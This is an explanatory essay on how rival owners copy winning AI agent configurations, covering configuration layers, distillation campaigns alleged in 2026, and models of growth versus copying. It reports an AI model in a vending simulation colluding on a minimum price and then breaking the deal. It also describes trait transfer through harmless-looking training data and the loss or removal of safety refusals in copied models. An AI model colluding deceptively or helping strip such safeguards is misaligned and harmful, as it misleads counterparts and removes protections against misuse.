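# When rival owners copy winning AI configurations: what spreads, who gains, and what is selected

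## What does it mean for an AI strategy to spread from one owner to another?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks for someone, such as negotiating prices, writing code or answering customers, with little human help. Firms, governments and individuals now compete through such agents, and some agents do better than others. A way of behaving that works for one agent can become common either because the party using it expands or because other parties copy it. Which of these happens affects who ends up with the money and the power.

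Suppose four firms sell the same office furniture, each with a quarter of the market, and each uses an AI agent to negotiate sales. Three of the firms require the agent to get a manager's approval before it grants a discount. The fourth, Firm A, lets its agent settle the price alone, and it starts to win orders because customers like a quick answer. If the rivals do nothing, Firm A puts its extra profit into more agents and stock until it makes three quarters of all sales, and the other three firms share the rest. If two of the rivals instead drop the approval requirement early enough, every firm keeps its quarter of the market. In both cases, agents that discount without approval end up making three quarters of the sales. A customer who deals only with the agents would notice little difference between the two markets, but the firms' shareholders would, because Firm A gains market share only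 in the first.

The owner of an agent is the person, firm or state whose instructions it follows. Economists call this the principal. A furniture firm that rents a model from Anthropic or OpenAI is the owner of the agent it runs, even though it does not own the model. The agent's configuration is everything that determines how it behaves: the model, its instructions, its tools, its memory and the software that runs it. A strategy is the pattern of behaviour that a configuration produces in competition, such as discounting without approval. The originator is the first owner to use a winning configuration, here Firm A. A strategy can become more common through growth, when the owners who use it gain resources, or through copying, when other owners adopt it.

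In practice growth and copying run together, but simple bookkeeping can separate them. Write sᵢ for the market share of owner i and xᵢ for the fraction of that owner's business that runs on the strategy. The strategy's overall share is then p = Σ sᵢxᵢ, and its change over some period is

Δp = Σ xᵢ Δsᵢ + Σ sᵢ′ Δxᵢ

where sᵢ′ is the owner's share at the end of the period. The first sum is growth and the second is copying. If Firm A rises to 40% of the market, its rivals fall to 20% each, and one of them copies, the strategy goes from 25% to 60%. Growth accounts for 15 of those 35 points and copying for 20. (Weighting the copier by its market share at the start would give 10 and 25, so the split is partly a convention.)

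Strategies and configurations can also spread separately. A rival might watch Firm A's agent close deals in minutes and write instructions for its own agent to do the same, without seeing Firm A's files. A strategy may also be unlike anything an owner would write down. In a test that the company Andon Labs ran in 2026, three AI models managed competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Proposing a minimum price and then undercutting it is a strategy, but apparently not the best one available, since Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

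### The layers of a configuration

How easily a strategy passes between owners depends a good deal on which part of the configuration produces it. Engineers often use the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", which *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts. The harness is everything around the model, and it determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where it keeps its records and when it stops.

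| Layer | What it holds | Form | Cost to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets, which make up the model | Very large files, often in the developer's hands only | Very high for leading models |
| Instructions | Rules, goals, persona, guidance for particular tasks | Small text files | Low |
| Tools | Actions the agent can take, such as sending email or querying a price list | Text descriptions plus program code | Low to moderate |
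| Memory | Notes and records from earlier work | Text or a database that grows with use | Cheap to store, slow to build up |
| Surrounding software | The program that runs the model, feeds it context and carries out its actions | Code, sometimes public | Moderate |

Most of the money goes into producing the weights. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the most expensive training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. Developers also pay for the experiments that come before the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of models it released. It estimates shares of 23% and 12% for two much smaller Chinese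 companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the cost therefore lies in finding out what works, and a rival who can learn that from the leader may spend only a fraction as much.

Instructions are the easiest part to copy. OpenClaw, an agent program introduced in November 2025, keeps them in a folder of plain text files, including AGENTS.md for operating rules, SOUL.md for persona and boundaries, and others for tools and memory. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls these files, together with the prompt that OpenClaw assembles from them, the agent's "configured identity and behavioral policy". *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that OpenClaw feeds the files to the model on every turn and by default cuts each one off at 20,000 characters, which is a little over 3,000 words of English. Anyone who gets hold of the folder can duplicate it in a second. Some of the harness's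 own logic can also be written as text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) proposes storing a harness's policy this way and using code only for exact operations, such as running tests.

*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) summarises work by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, who followed 2,303 instruction files for coding agents and found that the files change through frequent small additions. A rival would therefore be copying a file that keeps changing, and its owner may not know which additions matter.

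The expensive layer can still be the easiest to switch, because an owner who rents a model chooses it by editing one field in a settings file. If a developer sells access to everyone, two rivals can run identical weights before either copies the other. The weights are hard to copy only when their developer keeps them for its own use, and even then a rival can train a model on the winner's outputs, a technique called distillation.

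The best direct evidence on which layer of a configuration gives its owner an advantage comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a small real market in which AI agents bought and sold the personal belongings of 69 of the company's employees. The company ran four versions of the market at once with the same people and goods. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model; in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, where the median price was $12. Instructions had much less effect. Some employees had asked for hard bargaining and others for friendliness, but the difference had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once the analysts accounted for the aggressive sellers' higher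 asking prices. The market was a pilot with self-selected participants, and instructions written by experienced traders might have had more effect than those drawn from a ten-minute interview.

Laboratory comparisons partly agree. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) paired nine models with five harnesses and had agents sort scattered records into folders. Average scores differed by about 27 points out of 100 between the best and worst models, while the average effect of each harness was under one point. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) found a larger effect when it tested five smaller open-weight models on 107 medical tasks. The harness, together with how well it suited the particular model, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, and no harness was best across models and tasks. Much of the gap between harnesses came from how often the agent produced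 any answer, which may be less of a problem for stronger models. The medical result also suggests that a harness that helps the winner may do little for a rival using a different model.

Instructions affect an agent's manner more than these scores suggest. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, placed thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and changed one layer at a time. Rewriting the persona file moved the average post from 9 words to 261, while swapping the model moved it only between 92 and 216. The team had written the personas to be as different as possible and ran a single agent per condition, so the comparison favours the persona file. Longer posts also aren't a sign of success. But one line of text can switch on a behaviour like discounting without approval, and a strategy of that kind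 could spread from firm to firm in an afternoon.

### Selection among owners

In evolutionary theory, selection requires variation, inheritance and unequal success. This means that things differ, their differences carry over from parent to offspring or from one period to the next, and some variants multiply or expand more than others because of those differences. When these conditions hold, the successful variant becomes more common whether or not anyone planned it. Firm A's sales director may think the agent succeeds because customers love its jokes, when the real reason is its speed, and the strategy will still spread.

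The four furniture firms meet the conditions under either route, but different things get selected. When Firm A grows, the firms are the variants. Each carries its own way of selling into the next quarter, and some gain market share. When the rivals copy, the ways of selling are the variants, and one can spread from firm to firm without any firm changing size. Evolutionary theorists would call the way of selling a replicator, because it passes from copy to copy, and the firm an interactor, because it meets the environment as a whole.

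Selection still operates when owners choose deliberately. An owner who compares sales reports and keeps the configuration that sold most does what a cattle breeder does. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) similarly likens developers' choices among AI variants to domestication, but it is mainly about AIs that have their own goals. Among such AIs, a variant that leaves resources to humans will lose ground to one that keeps them, unless the expected punishment from humans is at least as large as the gain from keeping them. Perfectly obedient agents would remove that problem, since whatever they win goes to their owners, but the owners would still compete with each other.

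### Why obedience may not settle the matter

Even if every AI faithfully does what its owner wants, some owners will do better than others, if only because they can pay for better agents. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, imagines that each citizen has a personally loyal AI and points out that corporations and states would have theirs too, probably with far more computing power. The trading experiment gives this some support. Anthropic found that people with the weaker model did measurably worse but rated their deals as just as fair (4.06 on a seven-point scale, against 4.05 for the stronger model). This matters for copying because owners who don't notice that they are losing have no reason to copy anyone else's strategy.

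The larger worry, argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing it. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought. The second reason weakens as AI takes over that work. People who resist the pressure to hand over more tasks and decisions are displaced by those who give in, and losing economic influence makes it harder to keep political and cultural influence. The paper therefore argues that making each AI loyal is not enough. The main objection, made in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that if AIs obey, somebody is still giving the orders. Wages may vanish, but the income then goes to capital, which people own. The few dozen people in charge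 of the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and strong reasons to strike a bargain before competition removed them from power. The likely result would be an extreme concentration of power, which is bad enough, rather than its loss by everyone. The essay's rough guess, based on a couple of days with the paper, is that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

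Both sides rely on a claim about selection. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reads Kulveit and colleagues as describing a contest between many systems that weeds some of them out, whether or not anyone wants the result, and the objector asks how strong the pressure to compete ruthlessly would be. Neither claim can be judged well until we know what losing owners do. If Firm A outgrows the others, the owners who wanted a manager to approve discounts lose their market, and their preference disappears from it. If they copy Firm A in time, they keep their market but give up the manager's approval. Every owner then survives, cautious or reckless, and they all sell furniture the same way, so it is unclear whether competition still selects among owners when they copy whatever wins.

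## How can a rival copy a winning configuration, and how good is the copy?

Firm A's rivals keep their customers only if they can copy what its agent does before those customers leave. The four main ways to try are to get the agent's files, rent the model it runs on, train their own model on its outputs, or watch it work and guess its strategy. Each tends to give a less faithful copy than the one before, although a rough copy can be good enough to win an order for forty desks.

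### Copying the files

A copied file is identical to the original. The text files that set one OpenClaw agent apart from another total only about 50 kilobytes, and the program that runs them is free. Some owners publish their files. Wilson and colleagues, for example, printed the persona files and operating rules from their Moltbook experiment in an appendix, so anyone who rents the same models can set up the same agents. Other files leak or leave with employees who change jobs.

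Open weights make the most expensive layer copyable too. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download the numbers that training produced, and with them every ability the model has, including any that nobody has noticed yet. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the Chinese news report *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). At two bytes each, they would fill 5.6 terabytes, roughly a hundred million times the size of an OpenClaw agent's text files, and take about twelve hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Running such a model is harder than downloading it. Within 48 hours of the launch, demand was close to the limit of Moonshot's own machines, and the company stopped taking new consumer subscriptions.

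A rival who copies the file this way doesn't get whatever else the file depends on. If Firm A instructs its agent to check a table of profit margins before agreeing to a price, the rival's agent can't follow that instruction without the table. The rival may also lack Firm A's notes on past customers. Once Firm A edits its files, the rival has to get the new versions or start making its own improvements.

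A rival who has a model's weights can also train them further and sell the result under another name, and outsiders may then struggle to tell where the model came from. In July 2025 an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub about a model from the Chinese technology company Huawei. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that Huawei denied copying elements of Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei said it had developed and trained the model independently, and that the model was not based on "incremental training of other manufacturers' models".

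### Which layer carries the behaviour

The Moltbook experiment gives some guidance on which part of a configuration matters, which is useful to a rival who can get only part of it. The researchers ran a default agent alongside four agents with a new persona file, four on a different model and four with different operating rules. All of them woke about every twenty minutes for a week to read and post. Besides the length of posts, the researchers measured how often each agent asked questions, how often it used phrases of disagreement such as "however" or "I disagree", and how many of the site's communities it posted in.

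| What changed | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Persona file (four agents) | 9 to 261 | 0 to 23 | 3 to 33 | 4 to 9 |
| Model (four agents) | 96 to 216 | 0 to 3 | 14 to 20 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules (four agents) | 66 to 93 | 5 to 19 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 11 |

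The persona file affected tone as well as length. An agent instructed to be contrary asked questions and disagreed about three times as often as the default agent. The other layers had more effect on which communities an agent posted in. The agent that posted in the most communities, eleven, had rules telling it to verify every action first and to treat each session as a fresh start. A similarly cautious agent that kept its memory posted in only four. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent with no memory doesn't settle into habits, which is plausible but rests on comparing two agents. They call the persona file the dominant influence in their abstract, but conclude from a later comparison that no layer dominates on everything. The second description fits the counts better.

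The experiment has two weaknesses as a guide for copiers. The team woke the persona agents with an instruction to act according to their persona file, but woke the model agents with an instruction only to engage with the platform. Some of the persona file's apparent influence may therefore come from that reminder. The team also ran every new persona on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the experiment doesn't show whether the behaviour would carry over if a rival ran Firm A's instructions on a different model.

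### Renting the same model

A rival that rents the model Firm A uses pays for each use rather than for training, and it gets the model's full ability except what the developer restricts. It doesn't get Firm A's instructions, tools or memory, and it can't keep the model if the developer changes or withdraws it. In Anthropic's office market, a seller on the weaker model could presumably have removed most of its disadvantage by switching to the stronger one.

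Developers sometimes refuse to sell access to their models. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, but it says resellers sell access there anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests from AI developers with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic later accused two Chinese developers of passing off Claude's answers as their own in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies to customers as Kimi's. It says that DeepSeek did the same to some people who were using its models through coding tools. If this is right, those customers received Claude's full ability on those requests, but Moonshot and DeepSeek had not yet copied anything,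 and could not have kept supplying Claude's answers if their accounts had closed.

Renting from a rival also lets the rival see the renter's business. Anthropic says that the forwarded requests included footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and working login details for several large Chinese companies. The headline of Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) emphasizes this exposure more than the loss to Anthropic, reporting Anthropic's claim that Chinese models leaked Chinese users' data to Claude.

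### Training on the winner's outputs

Distillation requires only a supply of the winner's outputs, not its files or consent. Suppose one of the furniture firms wants its own model to negotiate the way Firm A's agent does. It writes a few thousand customer enquiries, sends them to Firm A's agent, which acts as the teacher, and saves each reply. It discards garbled replies and those that offer terrible terms. Then it trains its own model, the student, on the remaining pairs of enquiries and replies.

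The student reads the first enquiry and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might begin the reply. The training program then adjusts the student's weights slightly to make the token the teacher used more probable. It does the same for each later token, given the ones before it, until the end of the reply. After thousands of replies, the student handles new enquiries much as the teacher would. The firm tests the student and collects more examples of the kinds of enquiry it handles badly.

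The name comes from an older and more exact procedure. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), as a way to fit what a large model has learned into a small one. In their method the student learns from all the probabilities that the teacher computes, and not only from the answer it gives. If the teacher assigns scores zᵢ to the possible next words, its probabilities are

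pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is a number that the trainer chooses. The student computes its own probabilities qᵢ in the same way, and training reduces the quantity

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Say a customer asks for a lower price, and the teacher gives a 90% probability to starting its reply with "Yes", 9% to "Perhaps" and 1% to "No". Those are its probabilities at T = 1. At T = 2 they become about 70%, 22% and 7%. A higher temperature makes the teacher's less likely choices count for more, and those choices hold useful information, for instance that "Perhaps" is a much better second choice than "No".

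A rival who sees only the replies gets less information from each one. If the reply is "Yes", training reduces −log q for that word alone. With a very large number of replies to the same enquiry, the average would come to the same L as before, at T = 1, and the student would learn the same thing. In practice the rival usually sees one reply, or a few. Even after 100 replies there is a 37% chance that "No" has never appeared, in which case the training data contain no evidence that the teacher ever refuses.

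Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, draws this distinction in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He notes that companies selling access to their models don't reveal the information the 2015 method needs. He thinks what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data, meaning data produced by a model. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic also calls distillation a normal and legitimate method, but objects to rivals using it on Claude covertly and without permission.

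### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with most of the exchanges by MiniMax. The requests focused on what Claude did better than other models at the time, chiefly writing code, using tools and carrying out long tasks. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

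Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A copier can evidently pick a new target within a day, though it still has to collect the outputs, train on them and test the result.

By September the alleged scale was much larger. The table gives the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to each developer.

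| Developer | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; accused of secretly running a resale service to gather outputs |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
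| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count; accused of buying saved conversations |

Between the two disclosures, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges from April to June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September count covers some of the same months, so the two counts can't be added.

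The totals are a poor guide to how much training material each developer got. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected. Anthropic says that some developers also had Claude grade their models' answers and write practice tasks, and that Alibaba and SenseTime used Claude to build their training systems. This copying is broader than imitation, because developers use the rival's model to help run the laboratory as well as to supply answers. SenseTime's alleged purchases also show that a developer can distil a model without querying it, if someone else has saved the conversations.

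All of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported limits on chip exports to China. None of the three developers named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation, and Alibaba had no comment in June, according to Constantin.

The fullest replies concern Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had carried out large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and told reporters that its performance came from original changes to the model's design, including a new way of passing information between its layers. Researchers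 who commented at the time said the allegation lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). 李 reports that even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked Moonshot for releasing the weights, accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance.

China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the American claims as baseless. It added that many US companies have distilled Chinese models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The ministry was answering US officials and made the statement before Anthropic's September disclosure.

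That disclosure doesn't settle the argument over K3. It reports that Moonshot used Claude heavily in the months around K3's release and prepared some of the results for training. But it describes the campaigns as aimed at Anthropic's Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it recounts is Zhipu's. Even if Moonshot trained on many of Claude's outputs, most of K3's ability could still come from Moonshot's own work.

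### How much the outputs help

Lambert estimated from the February figures that Moonshot and MiniMax had gathered between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3 learned from about 20 billion tokens of example answers in the corresponding stage of its training, and he thought ten times as many would have been reasonable. The two companies therefore had enough to make a real difference to the later stages of training, if the material was good. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter, but that judgment is now out of date, because on the same assumption DeepSeek's two weeks in July would have yielded 120 to 300 billion tokens. Alibaba's three months would have yielded 1.5 to 3.8 trillion.

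Quantity is only a crude measure, as Lambert acknowledges. A developer that has no good training data for a skill can improve very quickly by training on a leader's outputs, while one that already has such data may gain little. Researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made a student worse, because they interacted with the student's other training data in ways that are hard to predict. Finding a mixture that works takes its own research, and Interconnects says the Chinese laboratories are probably very good at it.

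Copying is also limited by reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of how the best models are trained. The student attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. The attempts have to be the student's own, because a teacher's perfect solution shows a good way to do the task but not which of the student's habits lead to mistakes or how it might recover from them. Producing these attempts takes most of the computing power in this kind of training, and a rival can't avoid that by collecting another model's answers. It can still use the teacher to reduce the rest of the work, such as scoring. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against written criteria.

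Lambert concluded that distillation was probably not crucial to the Chinese models, and had expected the issue to fade. Anthropic argues that the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. It also says it found significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these developers collected, but it gives no figures. An outsider would want to compare the same student model trained with and without Claude's outputs. Without that comparison, the growth in traffic since February is some evidence that the developers find distillation worthwhile, but not strong evidence of a large benefit, because outputs are cheap compared with the alternative. Lambert describes distillation as a way for companies that are short of chips to use someone else's, paying as they go.

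A student model can also overtake its teacher. Lambert says that Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. A rival that starts with a strong model of its own and borrows only the skills it lacks could in principle produce a model better than both its original and the one it copied from.

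### Working out the strategy by watching

The least faithful route is open to almost anyone. A rival's sales staff can pose as customers, or ask real customers what Firm A offered them, and then write instructions that aim for the same result. This takes a few days. The rival gets a description of the strategy that is only as good as its own understanding, and none of the configuration that produced the strategy.

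That may be enough for a strategy as simple as discounting without approval. But the watcher may copy the wrong rule when what it sees fits more than one. Suppose Firm A's agent takes 8% off orders of more than twenty desks and gives no other discounts. A rival that has heard only from large customers will conclude that the agent gives everybody 8% off, and will lose money on small orders.

Watchers may also misjudge what causes an agent's behavior. On Moltbook, an agent that wrote 200 words at a time might have had a talkative persona file, or it might have been running on Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote about as much with the default persona. The difference doesn't matter to a watcher who only wants long posts, because they can ask for them in their own persona file. But a watcher who wants to copy the agent's success may ask for long posts when readers were responding to the quality of the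 reasoning, and so change the persona file when they needed a better model.

Published research is a more reliable version of the same route. Moonshot described one of K3's main design changes in a technical report in March 2026, four months before the model's release. A competitor who read the report could learn the idea for free, but would still have to write the code and pay for the training.

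### What copies carry by accident, and what they leave out

A copier can also pick up traits it didn't want. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) by instructing a model to love owls and then having it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to leave only numbers, then trained the original model, without the owl instruction, on them. The model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Training on lists from a model that had learned to misbehave made the copy misbehave too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

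The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation, for a simplified case, is that if two models start with the same weights, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs on any subject also moves the student towards the teacher in general. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Simon Schrodi and colleagues, traced the transfer to a few tokens in the data where teachers with different biases would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

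These results suggest that a developer who trains an unrelated model on Claude's outputs has little reason to worry about hidden traits, although the model will still pick up habits that show in the text. But if several of the furniture firms customise the same open model and then train on one another's outputs, a quirk of Firm A's agent could pass to the other firms' agents through order records that look harmless. Reading those records before training would not reveal the quirk.

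A copy can also lose the original's safeguards, which is the loss that worries Anthropic most. In February, Anthropic said that models built through illicit distillation were unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In September, it said without qualification that the protections do not transfer. It also says that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in these fields even when the exchanges it is trained on hardly mention them, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims and publishes no measurements with them.

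A copy could plausibly lose the original model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and replies, and these stay on the developer's machines. Others are refusals trained into the model. A student model trained on the original's replies could learn to refuse too, but only from examples, and a rival collecting solutions to programming problems will see few refusals and has good reason to discard them. Downloaded weights include the trained refusals but not the separate programs, and whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away.

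A copier may also add its own restrictions. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. A safeguard on the original can also keep an ability out of the copy. Zhipu reportedly gave up trying to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills and turned to models it judged less well protected.

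The same thing can happen in an ordinary business. Suppose Firm A's agent rarely proposes a price below cost, and a separate program blocks any that it does propose. The saved conversations will contain many quick discounts and almost no sign of the limit. A rival that trains on them gets an agent that discounts as readily as Firm A's, with nothing to stop it from selling at a loss.

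## Does the winner grow before its rivals catch up?

Every way of copying Firm A's agent takes time, from an afternoon for a leaked folder to perhaps months for a distilled model. Firm A keeps winning orders in the meantime. How much larger it gets depends on how fast it can grow and how long its rivals take to copy the agent.

### A model of the copying lag

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose the originator's sales grow faster than its rivals' by a rate g per year for as long as it alone has the winning configuration. After a copying lag of T years, every rival gets an equally good copy and all the firms grow at the same rate again. If the rivals' sales grow by a factor of e^(rT) during the lag, the originator's grow by e^((r+g)T). Dividing one by the other removes r and leaves

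s(T) / (1 − s(T)) = e^(gT) × s(0) / (1 − s(0))

where s is the originator's market share. The fraction s/(1 − s) is the originator's odds of holding the market, meaning its own share divided by everyone else's. An originator with 10% of the market starts with odds of 1 to 9.

| Growth advantage g (per year) | Copying lag T | gT | Originator's share when rivals catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 months | 0.1 | 10.9% |
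| 0.2 | 5 years | 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 6 months | 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 3 years | 6 | 98% |

An advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 1.2 each year. That would be a good result for a furniture firm, which has to build workshops and hire drivers before it can sell more desks. An advantage of 2 multiplies the odds by more than seven each year. That is hard to imagine in furniture, but a firm that sells software or advice through AI agents might manage it by renting more computing power.

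The two middle rows give the same answer because only the product gT matters. If AI lets winners grow ten times as fast and also lets rivals copy ten times as fast, the originator ends up where it would have been without AI, only sooner. Fast growth or easy copying alone therefore isn't enough to predict whether one owner will take over or owners will stay equal. We would also need to know whether AI speeds up growth more than copying.

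In the model, Firm A stops gaining customers once rivals copy its agent, but it keeps those it has won, because a rival with an identical agent gives them no reason to switch back. Real rivals would copy at different times and some would do it badly, which would prolong Firm A's growth. A rival that produced a cheaper copy could win customers back.

### Repeated wins

Competition usually continues after one win. Suppose that someone finds a better configuration every six months, that rivals take six months to copy each one, and that the growth advantage g is 2. If the same owner finds all of them, its share rises from 10% to 23%, then 45%, then 69%, and reaches 94% after five wins, even though its rivals have copied every configuration. If g were 0.2, the same owner would need 22 wins in a row to reach half the market.

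An owner might win repeatedly because it is better at searching for improvements, or because its earlier wins pay for more searching. If ten owners start at equal size, one win at g = 2 and T = 6 months makes the winner 2.7 times as large as each of the others. If an owner's chance of finding the next improvement is proportional to its budget, and its budget is proportional to its size, the winner is then 2.7 times as likely as any single rival to win again.

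Luck can produce much the same result between equally good owners. Suppose two owners start with half the market each, and a coin toss decides who finds each improvement. After 16 rounds, 45% of such sequences are at least as uneven as ten wins to six. At ten to six with gT = 1, the owner with ten wins is about 55 times as large as the other and holds 98% of the market. With gT = 0.1, it holds 60%. The typical difference in wins grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the gap in size tends to widen the longer the owners compete.

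A LessWrong post, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, describes an economy in which everyone has the same powerful AI, and the owners whose agents happened to pick better ideas at the start end up with enormous shares. The post calls this the market working perfectly. This outcome requires large owners to reinvest their winnings about as profitably as small ones. Firms that have to manage people and buildings often can't do that, but firms made mostly of software may come closer. Either way, giving every owner the same AI does not make them equally successful.

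### Separating growth from copying

The bookkeeping used for the four furniture firms can separate the effect of growth from that of copying. Suppose four owners each hold 25% of a market, and only one uses strategy A. That owner grows to 30%, leaving the others with 23.3% each, and then two of them copy strategy A. The strategy's share of the market has risen from 25% to 76.7%. Growth accounts for 5 percentage points of the increase and copying for 46.7.

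This split is a form of the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. In the usual notation it reads

Δp = Cov(w, x) + E(w Δx)

Here xᵢ is again the fraction of owner i's business that uses the strategy, and wᵢ is the owner's new market share divided by its old one. The covariance and the average both weight owners by their old shares. The general equation also divides by the average of w, which is 1 here because market shares always add up to one. The originator's w is 30/25 = 1.2 and each rival's is 0.933. The covariance is 0.25 × 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.05, which is the growth. Each copier adds 0.25 × 0.933 = 0.233 to the second term, so the two copiers together add 0.467, which is the copying.

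Biologists usually call the covariance term "selection" and the other term "transmission". Transmission is small for most animals, since a slow antelope can't adopt the genes of a faster one. In a market, it may be much larger than selection because owners can change configurations whenever they like.

The lag model predicts that an originator with a growth advantage of 0.5 a year will grow from 25% to 30% of the market if rivals take six months to copy it. Without copying, the originator would have needed about four and a half years at the same rate to bring strategy A to 76.7% of the market by itself. So when a strategy spreads through an industry within months and the firms stay about the same size, copying is the likely reason.

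Economists do a similar calculation for productivity, measuring how much of an industry's improvement comes from better firms gaining market share and how much from individual firms getting better. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that in American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987, about half of productivity growth came from improvements inside factories that stayed open, and about a quarter came from new factories replacing ones that closed. In American retail during the 1990s, by contrast, nearly all of the growth came from new shops replacing less productive ones, and large national chains played a disproportionately large part.

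These figures are an imperfect measure of copying, because a factory that improves may have copied a competitor or had its own idea, and the shares depend on the method of calculation. But the contrast between shops and factories is large, and one possible reason is that a successful retail chain can open another hundred branches, while an independent shopkeeper can't easily turn an old shop into a branch of a national chain. In retail, the originators were apparently better than their rivals at reproducing what worked.

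### Why originators copied themselves better

Winter and Szulanski (2001), in *Replication as Strategy*, call this the "McDonalds approach" and count more than 60 industries in which companies use it. They argue that such a company must first experiment to find a business model worth repeating, and only then fixes the model and reproduces it on a large scale. They therefore reject the common view that the company merely exploits a simple formula.

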